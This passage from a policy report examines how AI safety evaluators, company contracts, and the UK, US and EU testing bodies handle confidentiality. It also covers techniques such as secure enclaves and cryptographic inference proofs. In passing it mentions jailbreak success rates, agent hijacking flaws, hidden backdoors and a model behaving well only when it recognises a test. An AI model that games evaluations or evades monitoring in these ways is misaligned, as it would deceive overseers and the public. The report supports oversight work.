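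Korbak said OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that it had dismissed him because of how he had communicated with METR. In The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he adds that "talking to METR was my job" and that he believes the real cause was his warnings about losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Wang said OpenAI had cited a different reason in her case, her access to an executive's email. She said she had once needed that access for work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove it.

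OpenAI denies dismissing anyone for raising concerns. It says all three broke clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the misconduct went beyond their dealings with an outside evaluator. Outsiders cannot judge between these accounts, because the company has not published its evidence and may have legal reasons not to. METR declined to comment.

The three wrote to OpenAI's leaders urging them to keep the promise of embedded evaluators, preserve the ability to monitor models and support open discussion with outside researchers. The company said it strongly agreed. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* highlights the letter's more specific request that OpenAI state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Such rules would be useful whoever is right about the dismissals, because employees will say less to an evaluator if they think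 they might lose their jobs for saying too much. A contract could reduce the problem by naming the subjects employees may discuss freely and barring the company from punishing them for doing so.

### Who pays the evaluators

METR takes no money from AI companies. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* lists METR's donors as individuals, philanthropic organisations and public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. Transluce is not accepting payment for its pilot either, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and a workspace.

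Anthropic has a different arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will test Claude models and their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work. That averages at least $200 million a year per company, and Brundage and colleagues estimate that a high-assurance audit costs several million dollars. So a lack of money does not explain why the company under review has to pay its own evaluator.

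Anthropic accepts that funding its own evaluator is not ideal. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that the company would prefer pooled or government funding. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic as a client, but it also earns money by helping companies adopt AI, and a damning report on a leading model could hurt that business.

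The payment is more worrying because of Anthropic's publication rules. Anthropic's other partners have weaker publication rights than METR, and the company reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators. Faculty may therefore start out both paid by Anthropic and needing its consent to publish. If the two evaluators disagreed, METR would be more credible because it takes no fee from Anthropic and doesn't need its consent. In Gujarat, auditors reported more honestly under rules that included central payment and random assignment. Without waiting for a law, AI companies could pay into a common fund and let someone else assign evaluators to them.

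### Rules from outside

The one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the six companies' executives signed in September, makes independent evaluation one of its four safety measures but does not say how the reviews should work. The companies' contracts therefore determine who sees the full report and what reaches the public. A company could plausibly satisfy the Accord with a review on the terms METR had at Anthropic, or with one like OpenAI's summer exercise, from which the public got only a summary. Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026) notes that the Accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. The roughly 400 scientists making that call want a body that would set containment standards and keep a register of serious security incidents, which they say should eventually be public.

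State legislators have taken up private audits too. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits, which would make review a recurring duty instead of leaving it to the developer's discretion. California's AB 1405 proposes a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. The register would help people check an auditor's standing, but it would not list the auditor's findings. Another California bill, SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits over injuries. The public might then learn little more than who held a certificate, as with European medical devices, and an injured person could find it harder to win in court. Courts would have reason to ask what the certifier had examined before giving its verdict any weight.

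A compulsory annual audit would revive most of the contract disputes unless the law also specified who receives the full report and who decides on redactions. If the developer still chose the auditor and edited the public version, the audit would be hardly more independent than voluntary ones. A legislature could instead require the auditor to send the full report to a public authority, publish a version that justifies each redaction, and list the access it was refused. Transluce has already agreed to publish such a list, so at least one leading developer evidently finds this acceptable.

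## Government evaluators and commercial confidentiality

A law could require that auditors' full reports go to a public authority, but that authority would need staff able to judge them and enough independence to act on the findings. Britain, the United States and the European Union each have a public body that tests advanced AI models and has to protect companies' secrets. The British and American bodies see what developers agree to show them, while the European one can demand evidence.

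### The UK AI Security Institute

The institute is part of the British government's technology department, and Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* calls it the best-funded government AI body in the world. But Parliament has given it no power to demand a model, so developers can legally refuse to provide one.

In September 2026 the institute's access began to depend on another government. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked the two companies to withhold their newest models from the institute until American officials had tested them. Anthropic did not provide Claude Mythos 5.1, which it said was available only to certain American organisations. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*,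 wrote that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged the gap in a letter to a parliamentary committee, but pointed out that his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

The US apparently reversed its decision within weeks. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) relays a Telegraph report that developers could again share models with the institute before release. British law gave the institute no way to resist the first decision and would not prevent another like it.

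In 2024 the institute set out a policy of keeping the details of its methods confidential, so that developers could not game the tests, and publishing selected results without proprietary, sensitive or national security information. It therefore decides how much the public sees, within any terms it has agreed with each developer.

Anyone can request a UK government evaluator's records under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, but two exemptions protect companies. Section 43 covers trade secrets and information whose release would probably harm someone's commercial interests. Officials can use it only if the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in release. Section 41 covers information that someone else gave the government in confidence, if releasing it would give them grounds to sue. It has no formal public-interest test, but a court can excuse a breach of confidence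 that serves the public, so officials still have to consider the public interest.

Section 41 is a poor fit for the institute's own test scores, because the institute produced them rather than receiving them from the developer. To withhold the scores, officials would more likely rely on section 43 or on the exemptions for national security and unfinished research. A requester who disagrees can go to the Information Commissioner, an independent regulator, and then to a tribunal. Either can overrule the department, but an appeal can easily take longer than the model stays on the market.

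### The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The American centre, CAISI, belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. In autumn 2026 the government renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* noted in May that the centre had no permanent legal standing, so an administration can rename, redirect or close it without asking Congress.

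CAISI obtains models by agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to provide major new models before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), those agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026, and by then OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their agreements. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with reduced or no safeguards, and the agreements allowed testing in classified settings.

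Even this announcement was missing from the department's website within a week, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). People quoted in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* said the White House had ordered its removal while officials finished an executive order on AI.

President Trump signed that order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. It set up a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities and let the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models count as "covered". Developers may choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, under terms that protect confidentiality and intellectual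 property. The order rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence. Thirty days would allow a review at about the lowest of the four assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues describe.

The Trade Secrets Act and Exemption 4 of the US Freedom of Information Act restrict what officials can reveal about AI models, as they do for medicines. Since the *Argus Leader* ruling, a developer that normally keeps its training data private and shares it under a nondisclosure agreement has a strong case for keeping it secret, though the agency must still foresee some harm from release to withhold it.

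The government's own results may also be confidential. When a federal laboratory does research with a company under a cooperative research and development agreement, the law lets the laboratory withhold commercially valuable results for up to five years, even if federal scientists produced them. If a developer's testing agreement took this form, CAISI could keep its scores secret for longer than most models stay in use.

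The White House finished its voluntary testing framework by 1 August but did not publish it. This is the most conspicuous refusal so far, and commercial secrecy is not its main legal ground. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the text, the names of the participants and the legal authority behind the scheme. It sued on 1 September (Protect Democracy, *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). According to TechRadar, the group also wants an injunction to stop agencies from withholding records that are not classified.

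On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the records came to 60 pages, including the seven-page framework. Officials withheld the framework under exemptions for classified material, information protected by another statute, and internal deliberations. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* adds that the refusal came despite a September agreement between the two sides. The framework contains the rules of the review, not a company's test results, so a developer's trade secrets would have been a weak reason to withhold all of it.

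A judge hearing a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit can order the government to release records it has wrongly withheld. The act's exemptions do not entitle agencies to withhold information from Congress, so a committee could demand CAISI's results and then decide how much to make public.

### The EU AI Office

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, gets its powers from the EU's AI Act. It can demand documents and information from the developer of a general-purpose model. If the answers are inadequate, or if it is investigating a serious risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, which may include access to source code. It can also require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw a model from the European market.

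Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these powers with fines, including for refusing access or giving misleading answers. A fine can reach 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Office sent its first binding requests for information in August 2026. But the act's duties apply to models on the European market, so the Office's authority over a model that an American company uses only internally is less certain.

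Article 78 of the act requires the Office and anyone working for it to protect the confidential business information they obtain, including trade secrets and source code. They may request only what is strictly necessary. The article refers to the exceptions in the EU's trade secrets directive, which protect journalism and people who reveal wrongdoing in the public interest, but it does not give the Office a general right to publish secrets for the public's benefit.

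Outsiders can request the Office's documents under the same general access law that applies to the European Medicines Agency, with the same public-interest override. But two obstacles would be greater for AI. First, the law also protects investigations, and EU courts have let the Commission presume that whole files are confidential in competition cases. The Office could try to use that precedent. Second, the rule that opened the glyphosate studies to the public covers information about emissions into the environment, and very little of the evidence about an AI model is of that kind.

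### Two versions under the Code of Practice

Developers can use the EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they meet the AI Act's safety duties. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but a developer that does not sign must still satisfy the act another way.

A signatory sends the Office a full report on each of its riskiest models, normally by the time it releases the model. The report explains why the developer considers the risk acceptable and how it ran its tests. It must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the Office can ask for more. Random sampling prevents the developer from picking the most reassuring answers. The report also includes available reports by outside evaluators, as far as existing confidentiality agreements allow.

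The public gets only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce a serious risk. The developer can leave out sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken its safeguards, and it doesn't need prior approval for these omissions.

The Office should therefore have both versions of the argument. It could then make the kind of check METR made on Anthropic's August risk report. The Office could usually warn that a summary is misleading without revealing a secret.

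The full version can also omit evidence, because a developer is allowed to redact what its own country's national security laws require it to withhold. If the NSA classified its findings about an American model, the developer might be unable to share them with the Office. European officials would then lack some of the most important evidence, however strong their powers over the company.

The Code also calls for developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, without defining it concretely. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose three levels of access in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. At the lowest level, an evaluator can only query the model and gets minimal information about it. The middle level adds limited access to the model's internals and substantial information, and the highest allows full access, including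 the ability to retrain the model. They think these levels match the Code's standards of "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods, respectively. If they are right, a developer could claim to follow best practice while giving evaluators only the lowest level of access.

| | UK institute | US CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Part of a ministry, with no statute of its own | Part of NIST, with no permanent statute | EU AI Act |
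| Access to models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | Can demand it, with fines for refusal |
| What it publishes | Selected results | Guidance; model assessments halted in June 2026 | Article 78 limits it; developers publish summaries |
| Can public need outweigh a trade secret? | Yes | Not under Exemption 4 | Yes, on a request for documents |
| Who can overrule a refusal | Information Commissioner and tribunals | Federal courts; Congress for its own use | EU courts |

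### Comparing the published results

If commercial confidentiality limits what government evaluators publish, they are likely to publish more about models they can test without the developer's help. CAISI's record fits this prediction at first sight.

In September 2025 CAISI published a report of dozens of pages on the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek's models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, so CAISI tested three on its own servers. The report compared them with four American models on 19 sets of tests, explained the methods and gave each model's scores. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models. It was also far easier to hijack when working as an agent.

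The May 2026 announcement covered more than 40 evaluations in five paragraphs. It did not name the tested models or give any scores. Readers could not tell which developers had the weakest safeguards, what CAISI had tested for, or whether any company had changed a model as a result.

Companies have disclosed some results themselves. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two previously unknown weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. An attacker could have combined them with another flaw to take control of a session, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the problem within one business day. Confidential testing made the product safer in this case, but the public learned of it from a company that had a success to report. The public has no comparable account of weaknesses that a company was slow to fix.

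Britain's AI Security Institute has written in detail about models it tested with the developer's cooperation. In April 2026 it reported on the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which only selected organisations could use at the time. The model solved 73% of expert-level tasks. It completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model averaged 16. The institute warned that the simulated network had no active defenders, so the result did not show that the model could break into a well-protected company.

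Developers' system cards usually describe the institute's work in a short passage that gives the main findings but seldom enough detail about the tests for readers to judge them. The institute often has little time for these tests. Charnock and colleagues note that the institute and Apollo Research each had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Published account | Did the developer cooperate? | Status of the model | What readers learned |
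|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI on DeepSeek, 2025 | No | Public | Methods and scores for named models |
| CAISI's 40 evaluations, May 2026 | Generally | Some unreleased | A total, without models or scores |
| OpenAI on CAISI's tests, 2025 | Yes | Public | Two weaknesses and the repair |
| UK institute on Mythos Preview, 2026 | Yes | Limited access | Scores, methods and limits |
| Passages in system cards | Yes | Usually near release | Brief findings that the developer chose to include |

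### What else could explain the gap

Timing explains some of the difference. A score for an unfinished model may be wrong by the time the developer releases it, and a developer can reasonably ask an evaluator not to reveal a product before its launch. These reasons justify delaying publication, but not withholding results permanently. The American and British institutes tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and in late 2024 they jointly published detailed reports on both models within weeks of their release. The reports also show that evaluators can publish a full account under a voluntary agreement.

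National security is another reason for evaluators to withhold details. CAISI often tests models without their safeguards, and a precise account of how one helped with a weapon or a cyberattack could help somebody repeat it. Evaluators also have to hide test questions from developers whose models might train on them. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Max Fenkell of Scale AI gives this as a reason for governments to have tests that models have never seen. Both concerns have little to do with trade secrets and would also apply to a Chinese model.

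Politics can also affect which results a government publishes. The DeepSeek report suited an administration that wanted customers to choose American technology, and the Commerce Secretary used it to warn against relying on foreign AI. A report that found the same weaknesses in an American model might have been less welcome. As with the antidepressant trials, readers who see only the published results can't tell how the government chose them.

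In June 2026, officials including the National Cyber Director told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government carried out the executive order, according to the Hindustan Times article. This is the strongest evidence against a purely commercial explanation, because CAISI could have kept publishing on open-weight Chinese models if the only aim had been to protect American developers' secrets.

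CAISI still contributes to some published work. In October, Scale AI published the chemistry test it had developed with the centre, along with results from about 30 models. Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes guidance that CAISI helped write the same month. Neither replaces the government's own assessment of a named model, because a private company released the chemistry results and the guidance concerns how developers should handle incidents.

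Money could explain part of the difference between Britain and America. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. CAISI's allocation would pay for perhaps two or three high-assurance audits at the prices Brundage and colleagues estimate. Such a small budget could explain short or infrequent reports, but it would not explain an order to stop issuing them.

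Commercial confidentiality probably explains why some details are missing, especially about training and unreleased products, but it does not explain why the British institute could publish scores for a restricted model while its American counterpart published none.

### Could a state evaluator replace publication?

A government evaluator has advantages over METR or Apollo. Its staff can hold security clearances, so they can compare a model's answers with classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks that a private evaluator may never see. It can test several developers' models in the same way and tell ministers which is most dangerous. It does not need a fee from the company, and a legislature can give it the power to demand files, as the EU has done. If the evaluator can also order a developer to fix a problem, the public may benefit without reading the report.

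CAISI and the British institute have access to secret expertise but cannot require developers to provide a model. The AI Office has that power, though it may not receive classified American findings. The Congressional Research Service warns that the American scheme could miss risks if major developers decline to take part or if 30 days is too short. It adds that a government store of sensitive model details would attract attackers.

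Even incident reporting remains partly voluntary. Trump's new AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents, according to The Straits Times. A week later, federal agencies published guidance that CAISI had helped write. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies tell developers to meet any existing legal duties, but ask them to volunteer information about loss-of-control incidents and near misses. They also recommend telling the public as early as feasible, "where appropriate".

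A state evaluator is independent of the companies it evaluates but not necessarily of politicians. In April 2026 the White House forced out CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Tom's Hardware links this to officials' concern about his past work at Anthropic, with which the administration was in a bitter dispute. His successor resigned within months, and by November the centre had no permanent head. Two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office.

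Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Others told the news agency that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, and the administration might also be too harsh on a company it dislikes. A developer that got a poor result in a secret test would struggle to show that the reason was political.

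The NSA's role raises a similar problem even if everyone acts honestly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the agency's director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, carry out the assessments, while officials keep the final decision. These centres have secure facilities and do not depend on AI companies for money. Using them would improve the technical work without publishing anything secret, but it would do less to reduce political pressure because the government funds them.

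Most of the public's doubts concern matters that the government could disclose safely. *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, a commentary in Homeland Security News Wire, accepts that officials should hide details that could help an attacker, but argues that nothing justifies hiding the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging one. Without this information, people cannot tell whether a favourable decision reflects a safe model, a weak test or political favour. The Federation of American Scientists likewise wants published criteria for choosing the trusted partners who get early access.

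The US car-safety regulator publishes its crash-test results, as the Associated Press notes, so officials, drivers and engineers can all use them. Publishing only the outcome of an AI test would be less informative. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher quoted in the same article, describes an AI agent that books the right flight but makes a serious mistake on the way. An evaluator who checks only the booking will miss the mistake, and outsiders who see only that the agent passed cannot know what the evaluator checked.

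## Techniques for checking claims without publishing the evidence

Some claims about a file can be checked without seeing the file. A developer can prove which model produced an answer without revealing the model's weights, and an evaluator can run a secret test on a secret model without either side seeing the other's files. These techniques are still slow or limited. Simpler measures, such as delayed release, could settle some disputes that cryptography cannot.

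### Grading access

The three levels of access matched to the EU's Code of Practice are based on evaluators' distinction between black-box access (queries only), grey-box access (a limited view inside the model) and white-box access (full access). Grey-box access can include the probability the model gives each possible next word, and often the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples). *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) compares relying on black-box tests to doing biology without a microscope.

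Charnock and colleagues, who proposed the levels, explain that black-box tests are unreliable at finding backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave) because nobody can try every possible input. Deeper access allows fine-tuning, which can bring out dangerous abilities that ordinary questions don't reveal. But it also lets an evaluator use the word probabilities to work out a model's size and design. The paper suggests the lowest level for minor updates, the middle one for big jumps in ability, and the highest when the decision to release a model depends on the result. These levels describe what an evaluator receives, whereas the AI Assurance Levels of Brundage and colleagues describe how confident the evaluator can be in its conclusion.

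An evaluator also needs information and time. The least a company may do is answer questions about its own tests with only a yes or no. OpenAI, for example, attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Such an answer reveals no secrets, but the evaluator has only the company's word for it. The Code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but evaluators have often had far less time.

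Developers can give evaluators deep access to a model without handing it over. Tlaie and Farrell describe an arrangement in which evaluators can run any analysis they like on the model but cannot copy its parameters. This makes the model harder to steal, though the developer may be able to watch what the evaluators are testing.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defence think tank RUSI, drew on 39 experts and had Google's support. It lists seven security risks: theft of the model, reconstruction of its capabilities, tampering, bypassed safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that continues after the work ends. It rates these risks for six types of access, from simple queries to computing infrastructure, and assigns each protective measure to the developer, the evaluator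 or both.

This could improve negotiations, because a developer that refuses access could be asked to name the risk and explain why the recommended protection is not enough. But the matrix covers only the danger of granting access, so someone also has to weigh what an evaluator would miss without it.

### Keeping secrets at the evaluator

METR's confidentiality policy sorts information into six levels, from public to restricted within the organisation. Only staff working on an evaluation can generate or read an unreleased model's answers. They refer to the model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", even when both people in a conversation know which model it is. New staff practise answering awkward questions. The policy also covers less obvious leaks, such as calendar entries on a meeting-room screen, bets on public forecasting sites, or denying that METR has access to one model,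 which lets people guess about others.

These precautions address developers' fear that evaluators will take their secrets to rivals. They cannot rule out theft, as METR's stolen access key showed, and they also limit criticism. METR tells staff not to use non-public information when commenting on AI companies, and to avoid sweeping comparisons between the companies outside official communications. If a company removes an important finding from the official report, the people who know about it have few ways to correct the public record.

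### Private tests in sealed hardware

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory, so that even the computer's owner should be unable to see or alter what happens inside. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to use one when a developer will not reveal its model and an auditor will not reveal its test questions. The method relies on hashes, short strings of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Any change to the file changes the hash, but nobody can reconstruct the file from its hash.

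1. The enclave starts from published software and creates an encryption key. The chip signs a statement identifying both.
2. The developer and the auditor check the signature. The developer then sends in its encrypted model, and the auditor sends in its encrypted questions and test code.
3. The enclave runs the test and releases a single overall result.
4. It publishes a signed record in a public log, linking that result to the hashes of the model, questions and code.
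5. When someone later uses the model in another enclave, they can check that its hash matches the one in the log.

The prototype ran three standard tests of 500 prompts each on Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model. It used ordinary processors because the chosen enclaves did not support graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that normally run AI models. It produced 1.84 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, compared with 202 on a GPU without an enclave, and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens instead of $0.12. At those rates, a test that generated ten million tokens would cost $580 instead of $12, which a developer could easily afford, but it would take one machine nine weeks instead of 14 hours.

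Schnabl and colleagues expect enclaves on suitable GPUs to cut the extra cost to about five times that of normal use. They noted in 2025 that such enclaves could not yet span several GPUs, as the largest models require. They also had to compress the model, which then scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge test, compared with 58.9% uncompressed. An audit of a compressed model could therefore miss abilities present in the full model that the developer deploys.

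Everyone also has to trust the maker of the hardware, which for the prototype was Amazon, itself an AI developer. Running the audit on several makers' enclaves would make the result harder to fake but the secrets less safe, since a flaw in any one enclave could expose them. Charnock and colleagues note that existing enclave methods also require all the parties to be online at once.

Developers have their own reasons to improve this technology. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents related tools as a way to protect the company's model weights and users' data.

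### Proving which model answered

Cryptography can provide a similar guarantee without trusted hardware. In November 2026 Anthropic and researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare released FlashProve, a prototype that proves a particular model produced a particular reply. The provider first commits to a model by publishing a fingerprint of its weights, then attaches a proof to each reply (Anthropic, *Progress on provable inference for large language models*, 2026). Anyone with the fingerprint, the question and the reply can check the proof without seeing the weights, and the check fails if the reply came from a different model. Cryptographers call such proofs "zero-knowledge" because they reveal nothing except that the claim is true.

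Checking a calculation can take much less computation than repeating it. Most of a language model's computation consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. Multiplying two tables, A and B, with 1,000 rows and columns each takes about a billion multiplications by the usual method. To check a claimed answer, C, a checker can choose a random list of numbers, r, and compare A(Br) with Cr, which takes only three million multiplications. If C is wrong, the two results will almost certainly differ. Proof systems extend this idea to a whole model and hide the numbers.

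The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives the main costs:

| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the model | 39 minutes, for about 16 million requests |
| Proving | About 110 tokens a second on one GPU |
| Size of one proof (1,024 tokens) | 18.78 MB |
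| Checking one proof | 17 seconds on an ordinary processor with 24 threads |
| GPU time, compared with running the model normally | 72 to 94 times as much |

Proof times have fallen quickly. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model. At FlashProve's speed, that would take about nine seconds. As recently as February, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) described zero-knowledge checks as thousands of times slower than running a model without them.

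Proving every reply to every customer would still take far too much computation, but an audit requires far fewer proofs. For a test with 10,000 questions of 1,024 tokens each, one GPU could produce the proofs in about 26 hours, and storing them would take about 190 GB. A developer could do this before each major release.

FlashProve cannot yet handle many of the tests that matter most for dangerous AI agents. It is limited to 1,024 tokens, a few pages of text, while an agent may work for hours. It also supports only models that use part of their network for each token. The proofs conceal a model's weights but not its architecture, and how long they take to produce might leak information about the weights.

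The proof covers a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers and always picks the most likely next token, but commercial services usually use decimals and some randomness. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the whole-number version at every position, so a mismatch would not show that a provider had cheated. Looser checks tolerate such differences but give weaker assurance. Anthropic has announced no plans to use FlashProve in its commercial services, and its team does not promise that the paper, the formally verified protocol and the running code all agree.

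Some methods need less computation but have a small chance of missing a cheat. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the provider commits to a record of its whole calculation and then reveals randomly chosen parts. This cuts proving time from minutes to milliseconds. If one check had a 10% chance of catching a provider that always cheated, 50 independent checks would all miss it about 0.5% of the time (0.9⁵⁰). Those odds may be good enough for an auditor who can return repeatedly. *TOPLOC* (2025) records small fingerprints of a model's internal calculations for someone else to check later. The checker has to run the same model, so the method suits open-weight models or an auditor who already has the weights.

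Participants at *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) thought that proving which version of a model is running was feasible and commercially useful. This would help with AI audits, because developers often change the version that evaluators tested, either before or after release. If the model's fingerprint changed, users would know that the published results might no longer apply.

Developers could also commit to their training data, then prove, for instance, that it did not contain a particular set of test questions. Proving that they trained the model on that data and nothing else is harder, because it requires a proof about the training itself, which involves vastly more computation than generating a single reply.

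### What a valid proof leaves out

These methods can show that a stated test on a stated model gave a stated result, but not that it was the right test. If a model behaves well only because it recognises the test, the proof will still correctly confirm that it behaved well during the test. The real product may also have tools, instructions or filters that the test did not include.

A proof also cannot show that nothing relevant is missing. A developer could run 20 tests and publish valid proofs of only the three most reassuring results. Requiring developers to give advance notice of each major test, as EFSA does for studies, would make this harder, but a regulator would still need a way to find unreported tests.

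In Buck's terms, cryptography can reduce the need to trust an evaluator's facts but not its analysis. Better cryptographic proofs could have confirmed the test scores of Anthropic's unreleased models in METR's November assessment, but not the estimate that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, because that estimate depended on judgment and on evidence such as interviews.

### Hashes, delays and arbiters

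The evaluator would publish a hash of its unredacted report when it first submits the report to the company. This takes seconds and reveals none of the report's contents. If a congressional committee later obtained the full text, it could recalculate the hash to confirm that nobody had altered the report. A published hash would also let California's attorney general check that a developer had kept the original of a redacted safety document, as SB 53 requires.

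A separate hash for each redacted passage would let the company release one passage without the others. However, if a passage contained only a number, a competitor could hash every plausible number until one matched. The evaluator can prevent this by adding a long random string to each passage before hashing it, and keeping the string secret until the passage is released. The hash proves that the text is unchanged, but not that it is true.

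Delayed release works better for trade secrets that lose their value over time. The evaluator could deposit the full report with a trusted third party, which would publish it after a year, except for any passages the company showed were still sensitive. A year-old graph of training efficiency would help rivals less than a current one but would still let scientists test the evaluator's reasoning. Instructions for a weapon would need a permanent exception. The contract has to set the release date from the start so that the company can't postpone release whenever it likes.

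When a dispute needs an answer sooner, a second evaluator could read the full and redacted versions of the report and publish an opinion on each cut, as METR did for Anthropic's own report in 2025. This would take far less time than repeating the audit, but the company could ignore the opinion. An independent arbiter could make a binding decision, much as the European Medicines Agency does for drug companies. The company would justify each proposed cut, the evaluator would reply, and the arbiter would rule within a fixed period. The arbiter could also order a compromise, such as replacing an exact figure with a range.

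The arbiter would need enough technical knowledge to tell a training recipe from a measurement of risk, and it should not depend on the company for its income or appointment. A common fund could pay the arbiter. Unlike cryptography, arbitration requires no new technology, but a company would have to give up the final say over its own secrets.

### Measured against the five jobs

| Technique | Catching false claims | Informing decisions | Helping scientists | Exposing bad auditors | Deterring bad conduct |
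|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded access | Better with deeper access | Through the auditor's conclusion | Little | Shows what the auditor could see | If findings reach someone with power |
| Evaluator confidentiality | Indirectly, by making access safer | Indirectly | No | No, and may shield them | Little |
| Secure enclaves | False scores and swapped models | Links a score to a model | Scores, but few details | Shows which test ran, not whether it was good | Discourages faked results |
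| Cryptographic proofs | Swapped models and altered replies | Confirms which model is in use | Little | Can confirm outputs, not judgment | Discourages secret substitution |
| Published hash | Later changes to a report | No | Only after release | Only after release | Discourages rewriting |
| Delayed release | Yes, but late | Often too late | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the date is firm |
| Redaction arbiter | Misleading cuts | Yes, if it rules quickly | Depends on what it releases | Partly | Discourages excessive redaction |

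Scientists gain the least from most of these techniques, especially from proofs, which are designed to reveal as little as possible. Enclaves could offer them more if developers let approved researchers submit their own tests. A university team could then try a new method of detecting deception on an unreleased model and publish the result without receiving the weights. The developer would have to limit the number of queries and the detail of the answers, since someone with unlimited queries could gradually copy much of what the model can do.
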